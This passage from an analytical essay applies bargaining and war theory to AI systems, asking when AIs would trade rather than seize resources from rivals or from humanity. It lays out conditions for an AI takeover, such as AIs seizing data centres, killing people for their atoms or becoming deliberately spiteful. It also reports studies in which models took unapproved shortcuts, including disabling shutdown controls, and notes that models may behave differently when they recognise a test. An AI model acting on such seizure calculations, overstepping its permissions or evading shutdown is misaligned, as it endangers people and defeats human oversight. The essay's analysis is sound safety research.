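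Drexler expects satiable desires, and information goods that many actors can use at once, to strengthen the effect. He also gives reasons it might fail. Growth can't give everyone more of a positional good, such as high status, whose value depends on having more than others. He thinks vast wealth would reduce this problem, but that the desire for power over others would remain a serious one. He claims that actors with unequal resources could still defend themselves, but he doesn't make the case in detail. That gap matters because extra resources might also help one side win a war.

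If Drexler is right, growth gives A and B less reason to fight over the exact shares, but they still want the same resources, so their demands aren't complementary. His argument is about people, companies and states, and it is weaker for an AI with linear values. Such an AI would try for 90 per cent of the total whenever its chance of success was above about 56 per cent, however fast the total grew.

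### Why linear values may come to matter more

An AI could have both satiable and linear values. Suppose it wants one data centre to run undisturbed, and also has a weak desire for as many paperclips as possible. While it has few resources, it may use them all to protect the data centre. Once the data centre is safe, it has no better use for extra resources than making paperclips, even if it cares little about them.

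In Forethought's essay on trade between moral views, Moorhouse and MacAskill similarly argue that very rich people would use most of their resources on whichever of their desires diminish most slowly. These need not be altruistic, since someone might want thousands of blissful copies of themselves, or want to collect galaxies for their own sake. Patience could have a similar effect over time, because those who care as much about the distant future as about the present will tend to save more and so come to own more.

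The timing of a bargain may therefore matter. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people with mixed desires might get most of what they want from a bargain made now, through goods that quickly satisfy them. Once they are very rich, they value each additional unit of resources as much as the last, so satisfying them would take more resources. If AIs are similar, the same two systems might have complementary demands early on and compete for the same resources later.

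Moorhouse and MacAskill expect especially little trade between parties whose values are linear in resources and who do not discount the future. Each party values additional resources as much as the ones it already has, so neither has a surplus it can easily spare. Both are equally patient, so they can't gain by trading resources now for resources later. Linear values also make them risk-neutral, so neither would pay the other to take on its risks. They could still trade if they cared about different places or materials or, less probably, if they found a hybrid good that served both their values.

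Similar values don't necessarily help, as the two worshippers, Annie and Bob, show. This could be a problem for the first premise if developers who use similar methods and data produce AIs with similar goals. But it also matters how much each AI values what the other makes. If A values a red paperclip 90 per cent as much as a blue one, it has little to gain from trading with a maker of red paperclips, but also little reason to fight it. Annie and Bob are worse off because neither values the other's worship at all.

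### Different wants and opposed wants

So far, A has cared only about what it gets for itself, but an AI might also care what its rival does with the rest. In an essay on how to treat agents with different values, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines law-abiding people who spend their money on paperclips and stack them in their back yards. A tolerant neighbour would leave them alone, but one who wanted the world to contain as much pleasure as possible would see the metal as wasted.

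Carlsmith calls preferences about what other people do with their own property "meddling preferences". He points out that many ethical theories are meddling in this sense because they judge the whole world, including what happens on other people's property. A selfish AI that wanted only to run its own data centre might therefore be easier to coexist with than one with an ambitious view of what is good for the universe.

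Even a fairly mild objection to how the other side uses its resources can make war preferable to a division by preference. Suppose A has a 90 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of all resources. In the original example, A prefers having X alone, worth 0.9, to fighting, worth 0.72. Now suppose A also loses 0.3 for every unit of resources that B uses. Leaving Y to B lowers the value of the peaceful division to 0.6. The value of war falls only to about 0.67, because B would probably lose and have nothing to use, so A now prefers war.

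B could still secure peace by giving up a little less than a fifth of Y. It could also use Y in a way that A minded less, as in Tomasik's example of learning programs that don't suffer. Meddling preferences can therefore create opportunities for trade, but A no longer benefits simply because B wants something different.

Spite is harder to address in a deal, because it doesn't depend on what B does with its share. Suppose two equally strong parties are dividing a single prize, and each values a loss to the other half as much as an equal gain to itself. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, this spite shrinks the bargaining range from 0.20 to about 0.07. Complementary demands provide more protection. In the two-resource example, with the same degree of spite, dividing the resources by preference is worth 0.45 to each party, while war is worth 0.2. But if each valued the other's loss as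 much as its own gain, the game would be zero-sum, and no division could make both better off than war.

Clifton suggests that developers could create a spiteful AI by accident. If they select the AIs that score highest relative to their opponents, an AI can succeed by harming an opponent even if it also harms itself somewhat. An AI trained on human data might also learn hostile habits that those humans would not endorse on reflection. Omohundro describes how an AI could become spiteful deliberately, an idea he credits to Carl Shulman. The AI could change its own values so that it wanted revenge on anyone who harmed it, and then reveal the change to deter attacks.

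### What current AI systems appear to want

Researchers have tested whether current models take resources without permission, though they can't yet observe what a powerful AI would do with a galaxy. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models seven realistic office and computing tasks, each with an approved method and an unapproved shortcut. In one task, a cloud service was running out of budget, and the model could take credits from another team without the required approval. In another, the model could submit a job through an account with higher priority than its own.

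The models took such shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent, and two of Google's Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of the cases. Blocking the approved method raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. This looks more like taking what a task requires than seeking resources in general. The 86 cases also include other kinds of shortcut, such as disabling shutdown controls.

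*SysAdmin* (2026) reports similarly low rates. Models acted as administrators of a simulated computer system, and their estimated rates of power-seeking, which included taking unnecessary resources, ranged from zero to about 5 per cent. The test detected power-seeking every time the researchers explicitly prompted for it.

These results are weak evidence about whether AIs will have satiable values. A model that has to fix one team's budget has no obvious use for a million extra chips, so it may leave them alone regardless of what it would want in a larger setting. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) points out that experiments on power-seeking often measure whether a model escapes human control or wins by illegitimate means, which isn't the same as wanting unlimited resources.

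Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that all twelve models they tested were risk-averse in an investment task, though to different degrees. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) also reports risk aversion in every model tested. This is mildly encouraging, because an AI with linear values should be risk-neutral. But Buchanan and Foster also found that the models' preferences changed with the wording of the prompt, so they may not reflect any stable values. Even stable risk aversion would not prove that an AI was satiable, because an AI with logarithmic utility is risk-averse but always wants more.

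Developers might be able to train AIs to have more suitable values. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training them to treat resources as having diminishing value, so that even a misaligned AI would often prefer a modest, reliable payment to a risky rebellion. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues tried this with four small open models. They wrote descriptions of a character that cares less and less about each extra unit of money or computing power, and trained the models to behave like it.

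The target was a utility function on which an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth about $38. The function also has an upper limit, and a gain of $500 provides more than 99 per cent of the value that any gain could. An AI that really had this utility function would therefore be satiable as well as risk-averse.

The training worked best on the two Gemma models, which also became more cautious with computing time and, to a lesser extent, with lives saved. The larger Gemma model became too cautious when gambles were close to the intended threshold. All four models became more inclined toward immediate rewards, but their general tendency to seek wealth barely changed. Dhoot and colleagues leave open whether the resulting preferences are coherent enough for anyone to buy the models' cooperation.

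## When trading beats taking

Dividing resources by preference leaves A and B better off than no agreement would, but A might do better still by seizing everything. The optimist's third premise is that the gains from trade make agreement worth more than taking. A common defence is the theory of comparative advantage, according to which even a party that is better at everything gains by trading with one that is worse.

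Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the theory of comparative advantage in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. Freedonia needs 6 hours of labour to make 10 hotdogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

| | Freedonia's hours | Sylvania's hours |
|---|---|---|
| Each makes its own | 18 + 8 = 26 | 30 + 20 = 50 |
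| With trade | 9 + 16 = 25 | 45 + 0 = 45 |

With trade, Freedonia makes 15 hotdogs and 60 buns, Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hotdogs. In the time it takes to make a hotdog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns, but Sylvania could make only 1.5. This difference lets both countries gain at any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hotdog, and here the price is 2.

The economist David Ricardo's theorem of comparative advantage proves that two countries are both better off trading than leaving each other alone, but it doesn't compare trading with conquest. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* illustrates this with a variation on Ricardo's own example, in which England and Portugal trade cloth and wine. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, he would still want the Portuguese to do whatever work they did most efficiently. But whether they benefited would depend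 on what he wanted for them, because they could no longer refuse his terms and support themselves.

### The condition for taking

Suppose A trades with B but could try to seize what B owns, and that the attempt would end the trade whether or not it succeeded. Taking pays if

pR − K > G

where p is the chance of success, R is what B's resources would yield in A's hands, K is what the fight would cost A, and G is what A would gain from continued trade. K includes damage to A's own property and the risk of losing it.

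Suppose the scarce input in Yudkowsky's example is electricity instead of labour, so that Freedonia could use Sylvania's supply to run its own machines. Trade saves Freedonia 1 hour of electricity, and conquest would give it all 50 of Sylvania's. If Freedonia has an even chance of winning and fighting would use up 10 hours' worth, attacking gains it an average of 25 − 10 = 15 hours, which is more than trade does, so it attacks. If fighting would use up 30, attacking loses it an average of 5 hours, so it trades. Freedonia does better by attacking whenever fighting would use up less than 24 hours' worth. Without trade, that threshold would be 25, so comparative advantage makes trade worthwhile here but does very little to prevent conflict.

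*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* has a more extreme example. You need 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If you trade the AI a video for two hamburgers, you save 10,000 joules and it saves 10. But with the energy you used on that video, the AI could have made 500 of its own. If an attempt to take your energy would cost the AI nothing except the lost trade, it should try whenever its chance of success is above one in a thousand. (The post puts the threshold at one in fifty thousand, but this doesn't follow from its own numbers.)

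Continued trade can be worth much more if the parties keep producing new things for each other. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. No court could enforce a promise not to destroy humanity, since the court might not survive the breach, but courts could enforce many small bargains, such as trading computing power for a vaccine. In the paper's model, each bargain is worth 3 to each side, and attacking a peaceful partner is worth 5,000 but ends the game. After 1,667 bargains, each side has earned more from trade than it would have from attacking.

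The model ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein expect that including it would generally just mean that more bargains were needed. But if the parties trade weekly and discount the future by about 5 per cent a year, all future trade is worth only about 3,000, however long it lasts. At that frequency, trade beats attack only if the discount rate is below about 3 per cent a year.

Each side also has to expect the other to keep trading. If both attack, each gets 1,000, but a side that trades while the other attacks gets nothing. If lasting trade is worth 6,000, trading is better only when the other side is more likely than not to trade too.

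Patience therefore makes peace more likely in Salib and Goldstein's model, where an attack brings a one-time gain, but it can make war more likely when an attack brings a lasting income. In the cat video example, suppose you make 100 videos a day and a war would use up 10 million joules of the AI's energy. Your energy supply is worth 1 million joules a day to the AI, and trade with you is worth 1,000. If the AI cares only about the next day, it has no reason to attack. If it cares about the next 100 days, your energy supply is worth 100 million joules, and it should attack if its chance of success is above about 10 per cent. A patient AI might spare a partner whose work it needs and still attack one whose land or power plants it could use better.

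### How complementary demands change the calculation

In the two-resource example, A values all of X at 0.9 and all of Y at 0.1, and B has the opposite tastes. The table compares this case with one where A and B have the same tastes. The last column shows how much damage a fight would have to do to A to deter it, if A were certain to win.

| Who holds what | A's gain from taking (R) | A's gain from trade (G) | Cost needed to deter A |
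|---|---|---|---|
| Same tastes, half of everything each | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Complementary demands, B holds X and A holds Y | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Complementary demands, A holds X and B holds Y | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

With complementary demands, losses from a fight need to be only a fifth as large to deter A. Before the parties swap X for Y, A has less to gain from fighting because it can get most of what it wants by trading. After the swap, B no longer has much that A wants.

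The swap does remove one protection against attack. Suppose A has only an 80 per cent chance of winning. Before the swap, an attack is worth at most 0.72 to A and trade is worth 0.8, so A would not attack even if fighting used up nothing of value. Afterwards A has no more trade to lose, so it would attack if fighting used up less than 0.08. Salib and Goldstein similarly argue that trade in resources alone would protect people from AIs only until the resources had changed hands, so people would also need to do work that AIs valued.

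R rises again if A can convert what it seizes. If A could turn a unit of Y into half a unit of X, Y would be worth 0.45 to it instead of 0.1. A might also sell Y to a third system, C. If C gave A a quarter of a unit of X for each unit of Y, Y would be worth 0.225 to A, more than twice its value without a buyer. A world with many AIs that want different things also has many possible buyers for seized resources, which weakens the case that complementary demands make conflict less likely. Such demands reliably lower R only when the taker has no use for the resource and can't sell it. This is true of a particular data centre that only B cares about, but not of a stock of general-purpose chips.

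AIs may also lose less than states do by destroying a trading partner. People now account for most of the value of production, as *AGI & War* points out, so an invader that kills them or drives them away destroys much of what it wanted to capture. An AI that captures a data centre could delete the system running there and run copies of itself on the same chips, losing only whatever the other system did better. It might avoid even that loss if it could copy the other system and make the copy work for it.

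### Horses, Arnault and the price of sunlight

The best-known dispute about trading and taking concerns people and AIs rather than AIs with similar power. Yudkowsky reminds those who rely on comparative advantage that it didn't save horses from the glue factory once cars replaced them. A horse may always have a comparative advantage at some task, but its work may be worth less than the hay it eats.

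The same could happen to people. Suppose a worker needs 10 units of energy a day to live, and an AI could do the same work with 2. An AI short of energy would give at most 2 units for that work. Salib and Goldstein, who think human labour could remain valuable for a long time, accept this limit. They imagine an AI that wants to discover prime numbers and hires people to maintain its servers, so that it can spend its own resources on mathematics. If the AI is short of energy and people use more of it than its robots would, it has no reason to hire them.

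*AGI will not make labor worthless* replies that people are far from perfect substitutes for AIs, so they can specialise as horses could not, and that people also own the wealth that automation will create. The first point supports a larger G. The second assumes that people can keep what they own, which is the question at issue. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* argues instead that comparative advantage never applied to horses, because they didn't choose to trade with their owners and couldn't leave. It adds that people facing a superintelligence would probably be in the same position.

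Yudkowsky uses his other example to argue against the idea that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Earth receives about 0.000000045 per cent of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to give up that fraction of the sunlight to leave a gap for Earth. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and he won't send you $77 just because he could easily afford it. You could sell him a cookie for that price only if he wanted one and couldn't get it for less elsewhere.

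Matthew Barnett, of the AI start-up Mechanize, thinks AIs with goals unlike ours are more likely to negotiate with people than to fight them, because fighting usually leaves both sides worse off than a settlement would. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, he argues that legal rights would let such AIs bargain openly instead of concealing what they want. A critic in the comments on *The Sun is big* similarly argues that the United States could easily occupy Costa Rica but doesn't, because it would lose a little and gain even less. An AI that wanted to kill people for their atoms would have to overcome their resistance and any laws that protected them, and might lose the trust of other AIs, to get atoms it could find almost anywhere.

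Both sides could accept the condition pR − K > G, but they disagree about whether K would be smaller than R. The critic concedes that if K were zero, such an AI would have reason to kill people for even a tiny benefit. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that an AI with advanced nanotechnology could kill everyone before anyone fought back, so K would be close to zero. They add that more energy early on would let the AI reach stars that the expansion of the universe will otherwise put out of reach. The critic expects nanotechnology to develop gradually and spread widely, which would give people time to build defences. The disagreement therefore depends mainly on how suddenly one AI could get far ahead of everyone else.

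We can roughly estimate how small K would have to be. An AI that collects all the sunlight that misses Earth would gather as much energy in about 0.014 seconds as Earth receives in a year. If a war used up one day's worth of the AI's energy, it would need about six million years to recover that energy from Earth's sunlight alone. So a fairly small loss could deter an AI that cared about the next thousand years, but perhaps not one that cared equally about the next billion. This estimate leaves out the value of Earth's land and matter. An AI that hasn't yet left Earth would find these far more tempting, since they would be nearly all the resources within its reach. It would probably also be weaker then, so it would lose more in a fight.

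Comments on Dung's *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* discuss whether peace today depends on shared human values. One commenter points out that economic models of war treat the parties as entirely selfish and still don't predict constant fighting, so AIs with alien values should be no more warlike than selfish states. Another replies that people may come to produce little compared with what they consume, and that societies have often killed or dispossessed such groups, as communist governments did with landlords. That reply seems right about G, which would be close to zero, so Barnett's case would depend almost entirely on K.

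### What a much weaker party can obtain

AIs of similar strength are in a much better position. The next table shows how much A would gain or lose by choosing war over a peaceful division. If A and B have the same tastes, each gets half of everything in the division. If their demands are complementary, A gets X and B gets Y. As before, the winner of a war takes whatever survives.

| | Same tastes | Complementary demands |
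|---|---|---|
| Equal strength, war destroys 20% | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| A wins 99.9% of the time, war destroys 0.1% | +0.5 | +0.1 |

When the two AIs are equally strong, complementary demands make war five times as bad a choice for A. When A is overwhelmingly stronger, complementary demands cut its gain from war by about four fifths but don't eliminate it. War would then have to destroy about 10 per cent of everything to deter A from taking Y as well as X.

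B could settle for only part of Y. As in the one-prize model, both sides would prefer some settlement to war, but B can hold out for no more than it can make A lose by fighting. In the second row of the table, B can keep at most 0.2 per cent of everything if both have the same tastes, and at most 2 per cent of Y if their demands are complementary. The share of Y is worth nine times as much to B, but it is still very little.

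A settlement can therefore be rational for both sides and still be a disaster for the weaker one. Housing everyone at Bangladesh's population density would take about 5 per cent of the world's land, not counting farms. If an AI would lose less by going to war than by giving up that land, it and some of humanity may still prefer certain deals to war, but the AI would not accept any deal that let everyone survive. Even if Barnett is right that negotiation is more likely than war, people could end up far worse off than they are now.

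B can improve its terms by making war more destructive. Salib and Goldstein suggest in a footnote that people might build a "dead hand", a system that would destroy resources AIs valued if they took over. Suppose B could credibly threaten to destroy 5 per cent of all resources. If A and B had the same tastes, B could keep about 5 per cent of everything, but if their demands were complementary, it could keep about half of Y, because A would be risking the X it valued to gain Y, which it hardly wanted. So complementary demands are most useful to a weak party that can do at least some damage, and they give it very little to bargain with if it can do almost none.

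### Leaving the weaker party something to produce

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues that people could avoid losing everything even if they couldn't punish an AI. In his model, an AI wants zinc that people own. If people can punish theft, the AI buys the zinc. If they can't punish theft but can move their production to a rival AI's territory, the first AI takes only part of what they produce so that they don't leave. If one AI controls everything, it can still choose to tax people so that they keep producing.

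For example, suppose that seizing everything would bring the AI 10 units of zinc this year and 2 in every later year, because people would have little reason to produce more. A tax would bring in 6 units every year. The AI prefers the tax if it values next year's zinc at least half as much as this year's.

Thompson also considers an AI that has only one chance to take anything. People could produce just enough for themselves, leaving nothing worth stealing. An AI that was patient enough would then pay in advance for a larger supply. He concludes that people would lose everything only if they couldn't punish the AI, they couldn't leave, and the AI was impatient.

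This usefully corrects the idea that a party with overwhelming power always takes everything. But in the cases of flight and taxation, the AI never pays for its zinc. It mostly leaves people alone because it wants their future output, and the arrangement can be peaceful without being a trade. The model also assumes that the AI needs people to produce the zinc. If it could run the mines better itself, the land would be worth more to it without the people, and patience would make seizure more attractive, as in the cat video example. Thompson's argument is stronger in a multipolar world, where rival AIs might compete for people's work, though he notes that they could also collude.

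The history of land deals between the United States and Native American nations is a suggestive test of what happens as the difference in power grows. *Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994) models the choice between fighting and negotiating. According to The American Conservative's summary, the choice depended on their relative costs, so violence became more likely when the cost of fighting fell. The International Center for Law & Economics reports that Anderson and McChesney found many treaties and few battles up to about 1830, after which warfare became the main way of settling disputes.

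One proposed cause is the standing army the United States established during the Mexican War of the 1840s. Before then, according to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias. Afterwards they could leave much of the fighting to the army, which lowered K for them. Other things changed in the same decades, including where the frontier was, so the timing alone can't establish the cause.

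Unequal power also affected the nations that sold their land. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, concluded from the treaties that the US government had used its military superiority to pay less for the land.

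## Hidden strength and hidden wants

The optimist's fourth premise is that AI systems can find agreements they prefer to fighting, and can keep them. Even finding one may be hard. In most of the examples so far, A and B each knew how strong the other was, what it wanted and what it would lose in a war. If B keeps some of this secret, A has to guess what B will accept, and a wrong guess can start a war that both would have made concessions to avoid.

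### Guessing what a rival will accept

An example shows how this happens. The numbers are chosen for simplicity and are not estimates. A and B dispute a prize worth 1, and both know that A would win a war with probability p. War would reduce A's payoff by a known amount c. It would reduce B's payoff by an amount between 0 and C, with every value equally likely. Only B knows the exact amount. A makes one final demand, and B either accepts it or fights.

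Suppose A demands p + z, so that z is how much it asks for beyond its chance of winning. B keeps 1 − p − z if it accepts, and expects 1 − p minus its own cost if it fights. B therefore fights if its cost is below z, which has a probability of z/C. A gets p + z in peace and p − c in war, so its average payoff is

p − c + (1 − z/C)(z + c)

This is largest when z = (C − c)/2. Dividing that by C gives the chance of war:

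(C − c)/(2C)

If C is 0.4 and c is 0.1, the chance of war is 37.5 per cent. The table shows why A accepts such a large risk when the two sides are equally strong.

| A's demand | Chance of war | A's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.55 | 12.5% | 0.531 |
| 0.65 | 37.5% | 0.556 |
| 0.75 | 62.5% | 0.531 |

A could guarantee peace by demanding 0.50, because B would gain nothing by fighting even if it had no costs. But A does better on average by demanding 0.65 and sometimes having to fight. Fearon proves more generally that, for a wide range of beliefs about B's costs, some risk of war remains as long as A's own costs are low enough, even when the two sides agree exactly on who would win.

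Raising C doesn't always make war less likely, either. If C were only 0.2, the chance of war would be 25 per cent. Doubling C makes war worse for B on average, but it raises the risk of war because it also makes B harder to predict.

Now suppose that peace would also let A and B continue a trade worth t to each of them, and both know this. B then fights only if its cost of fighting is below z − t. A's best demand is the same as before, so the chance of war falls by t/C until it reaches zero. The chance is 25 per cent when t = 0.05 and zero when t = 0.15. Once the chance is zero, any further gain from trade lets A demand more. If t were 0.2, A could demand 0.70 and B would accept whatever its costs were.

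In this model, then, gains from trade make war less likely as well as making peace more valuable, which is what the optimist needs.

### Would A just demand more?

The obvious objection is that A will notice B's reluctance to fight and exploit it. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) argues that rational states build everything they know into their demands, so only what they don't know can cause a war. He compares a state to an archer who has already allowed for every condition he can predict, so that only something he couldn't foresee can make him miss. In Gartzke's example, A's demand always has an even chance of leading to war.

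Gartzke, Li and Boehmer (2001), in *Investing in the Peace*, apply this reasoning to trade. Two equally strong states dispute $100. War would cost A $20 and B between $0 and $40, but A doesn't know B's exact cost. They calculate that A offers B $30, which B rejects half the time. If peace also brings each side $10 from trade, A cuts its offer to $20 and B still rejects it half the time, so trade doesn't make war less likely.

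But *How Opportunity Costs Decrease the Probability of War* (Polachek and Xiang, 2008) points out that these are not A's best offers. Without trade, A would earn $52.50 on average by offering $40, compared with $50 by offering $30. With $10 of trade, A would earn $70 by offering $40, compared with $60 by offering $20. B would always accept the $40 offer, so the trade prevents war entirely in the critics' own example.

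The disputed assumption is that A counts its own losses when it chooses a demand. In Gartzke's model, A ignores them, which is equivalent to setting c to zero and makes the chance of war exactly one half. In the worked case with t = 0.05, A could raise its demand from 0.65 to 0.70 and leave the risk at 37.5 per cent, but its average payoff would fall from 0.625 to 0.619 because it would be risking its own share of the trade. Even if only B gained from trade, A would raise its demand by only half of B's gain, so the risk would still fall.

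Morrow (1999) raises a stronger objection in *How Could Trade Affect Conflict?*. The prospect of losing trade makes a challenger less willing to fight, but it also makes the target more willing to concede, which gives the challenger more reason to start a dispute. Morrow concludes that the net effect on conflict could be positive or negative. He rejects a different assumption of the worked case, that A always makes a demand.

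Suppose A holds 0.56 of the prize, and B will fight only if A challenges it. Without trade, a challenge is worth 0.556 to A, so A leaves things as they are. With a gain from trade of t = 0.05, leaving things alone is worth 0.61 and a challenge is worth 0.625, so A challenges B, and the chance of war rises from zero to 25 per cent. With t = 0.15, A still challenges B, but B always gives in, so A gets better terms without a fight. A modest gain from trade can therefore cause a war if one party was only just content without it. If A holds less than 0.556 to begin with, it will challenge B with or without trade, and trade can only reduce the risk of war.

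### Why B can't simply tell A

B may be unable to avoid a war that hurts it just by announcing its secret. A B with low costs of war would want A to know, since A would then demand less, but a B with high costs would also claim that its costs were low. A would therefore learn nothing from the claim. Fearon adds a free announcement by B to his model and finds that it has no effect on the risk of war, provided A doesn't choose its demand at random.

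In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. German leaders largely discounted such warnings because they knew that Russia had a reason to give them whether or not it meant to fight. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

B can be more convincing if it backs its message with an action that a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising troops. Such actions often carry a real risk of war. Trade may offer a safer method. Gartzke and colleagues suggest that a state can prove its resolve by sacrificing some of its own trade or investment, because a state unwilling to fight would rather keep the income. During the Agadir crisis of 1911, a dispute over Morocco, France and Britain withdrew funds from German banks. Germany faced a financial crisis in September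 and conceded in November.

AI systems with complementary demands would have a lot of trade to interrupt, so they could send such signals without fighting. But this explanation is less distinct from the simpler argument than Gartzke and colleagues suggest because, as Polachek and Xiang reply, cutting off trade is a credible signal only if it harms the system that does it.

### Hidden strength is the harder problem

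B might instead be hiding how strong it is. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. According to Fearon, Japan couldn't correct the Russians' mistake because they had no reason to believe its boasts, and a detailed account of how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. AI systems that fight through software may face the same problem. A system that demonstrated how it could break into a rival's data centres would show the rival which weaknesses to fix.

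In the worked case, where only B's costs are secret, an even split would always prevent war, but A prefers to gamble on getting a larger share. Secrets about strength, by contrast, can make it impossible to guarantee peace. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, prove this for every bargaining procedure, from a single offer to lengthy mediation, as long as either side can refuse the result and the costs of war are low enough.

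In a small example, A and B are dividing something worth 1. Each is equally likely to be strong or weak, and knows only its own strength. In a war, equals have an even chance of winning and a strong side beats a weak one 80 per cent of the time, so a strong side expects to win 65 per cent of the time. If war reduces each side's expected gain by 0.05, a strong side expects 0.60 from fighting and won't accept less in peace. A procedure that always ended in peace could not give more on average to a side that claimed to be strong, because a weak side would then make the same claim. It would therefore have to give each side at least 0.60 on average, whatever its strength. That adds up to at least 1.20, which is more than there is to share, so no procedure acceptable to both sides can guarantee peace here.

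An outsider could close the gap by adding 0.2 to the prize, and Fey and Ramsay discuss such subsidies from a third country or an international organisation. Trade worth 0.1 to each side would have the same effect. To rule out war in this example, the cost of war and the gain from trade must add up to at least 0.15 for each side. Complementary demands can therefore solve even this problem if they are strong enough, but smaller gains from trade leave some risk of war under any procedure.

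### Hiding what one wants

In all these examples, both sides knew the gains from trade. But those gains depend on what A and B want, and each has a reason to hide that. In the two-resource example, A values X at 0.9 and Y at 0.1, and B has the opposite tastes. Suppose they are equally strong and war would destroy a fifth of everything. If both are honest, the Nash solution gives X to A and Y to B, so each gets a payoff of 0.9. If A instead claims to value X and Y equally, the same rule gives it X and about 18 per cent of Y, supposedly to compensate it for giving up the rest.

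This lie raises A's payoff from 0.90 to 0.92 and lowers B's from 0.90 to 0.74. A gains little because it has little use for Y, so strongly complementary demands weaken the motive to lie. Bolder lies are also risky for A. If A claimed to have exactly B's tastes, an even split of both resources would satisfy the rule, and A would get only 0.5. A has more to gain from lying if it can sell Y to a third system.

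A's uncertainty about how much B values trade can itself cause a war. Suppose both sides know that B would lose nothing in the fighting, but trade with A is worth between 0 and 0.4 to B, and only B knows the exact value. If A would lose 0.1 from war in total, the calculation is the same as in the first worked case, and the chance of war is again 37.5 per cent. Without the trade, A would have demanded a share exactly equal to its chance of winning, and B would have had no reason to refuse. So the protection from complementary demands depends on both sides knowing roughly how complementary those demands are.

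The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this kind of secrecy can prevent trade even between parties that could never fight. In their model, a seller owns an object that a buyer might want. Each knows only its own valuation, and the ranges of possible valuations overlap, so neither can be sure that a sale would benefit both. No procedure that both parties join voluntarily, without an outside subsidy, can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

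Each party has an incentive to misstate what the object is worth to it. A seller who would accept 0.2, for example, may hold out for 0.4. One way to remove this incentive is to charge the buyer only what the object is worth to the seller, and to pay the seller what it is worth to the buyer. Each then receives the whole gain from the sale, but a third party has to contribute an amount equal to that gain. Without this outside money, some sales that would benefit both parties must fail.

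If the buyer's and seller's valuations are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the best possible procedure completes a sale only when the buyer's valuation is at least 0.25 higher than the seller's. This prevents about 44 per cent of the worthwhile sales, but they are the least valuable ones, so the parties lose only about 16 per cent of the possible gains.

The theorem applies only when the parties are unsure whether a sale is worthwhile at all, which limits how far it weakens the case for complementary demands. Fey and Ramsay note that trade in this model can always be efficient if both parties know there is something to gain. Suppose B owns some of X, and both systems know that it is worth at least 0.7 to A and at most 0.3 to B. They can agree on a price of 0.5, and neither would gain by lying about its exact value. Systems whose demands are only mildly complementary would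 have more trouble, because each might doubt that a trade was worthwhile.

### Settling many questions together

Bargaining over many things at once can also reduce the loss. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 2007 that if the parties link many similar decisions, they can come close to the result they would reach if everyone were honest.

Suppose A and B have to divide 100 sites. Each system values each site at either 3 or 1, with equal probability, and only it knows which. If they settle the sites one by one, both will claim to value every site at 3, so tossing a coin for each site would work just as well. Each then gets a total value of about 100. Now suppose that each system may claim a value of 3 for only 50 sites. A false claim about one site uses up a claim that the system would rather make about another, so each does best by being as honest as the limit allows. Giving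 each site to the system that values it more, and tossing a coin for ties, yields about 125 each.

The limit sometimes forces a system to misreport its values. For example, if A values 53 sites at 3 but can report that value for only 50, it has to understate the other three. As the number of decisions grows, these errors affect a smaller share of them, and the loss approaches zero.

The method works less well if a single hidden fact about A's goals determines how much it values all 100 sites. In the example, A's value for one site is unrelated to its value for the next, and B knows how often A should value a site highly. But if A secretly wants only sites with cheap electricity, B would not know how many high claims to allow, and adding more sites wouldn't help it find out. The parties also have to settle all the sites in one binding agreement. If A can take the sites it wants and then reopen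 negotiations over the rest, the limit on high claims no longer restrains it.

### Unlike minds

The argument so far assumes that the parties reason perfectly from different information. Goldstein adds that very different kinds of mind may misjudge each other even when they have the same evidence. His subject is a war between AI systems and humanity, which would have no precedent. Nobody knows how to turn an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into its chance of winning a war. AIs may also behave unpredictably in new situations and make decisions far faster than people can. Even if both sides found the outcome hard to predict, they might make different errors because they would analyse the evidence differently. Goldstein expects bluffing to have a larger effect when both sides start out this uncertain.

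He also thinks that people and AIs would lack focal points, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for solutions that stand out to everyone without discussion. For example, when people can win a prize by all choosing the same positive number without conferring, most choose 1. Schelling argued that enemies limit their wars in a similar way, by stopping at a coastline or not using poison gas. These limits work best when both sides have something comparable to lose. An army may spare enemy cities to protect its own, but an AI may have no cities or civilians to protect.

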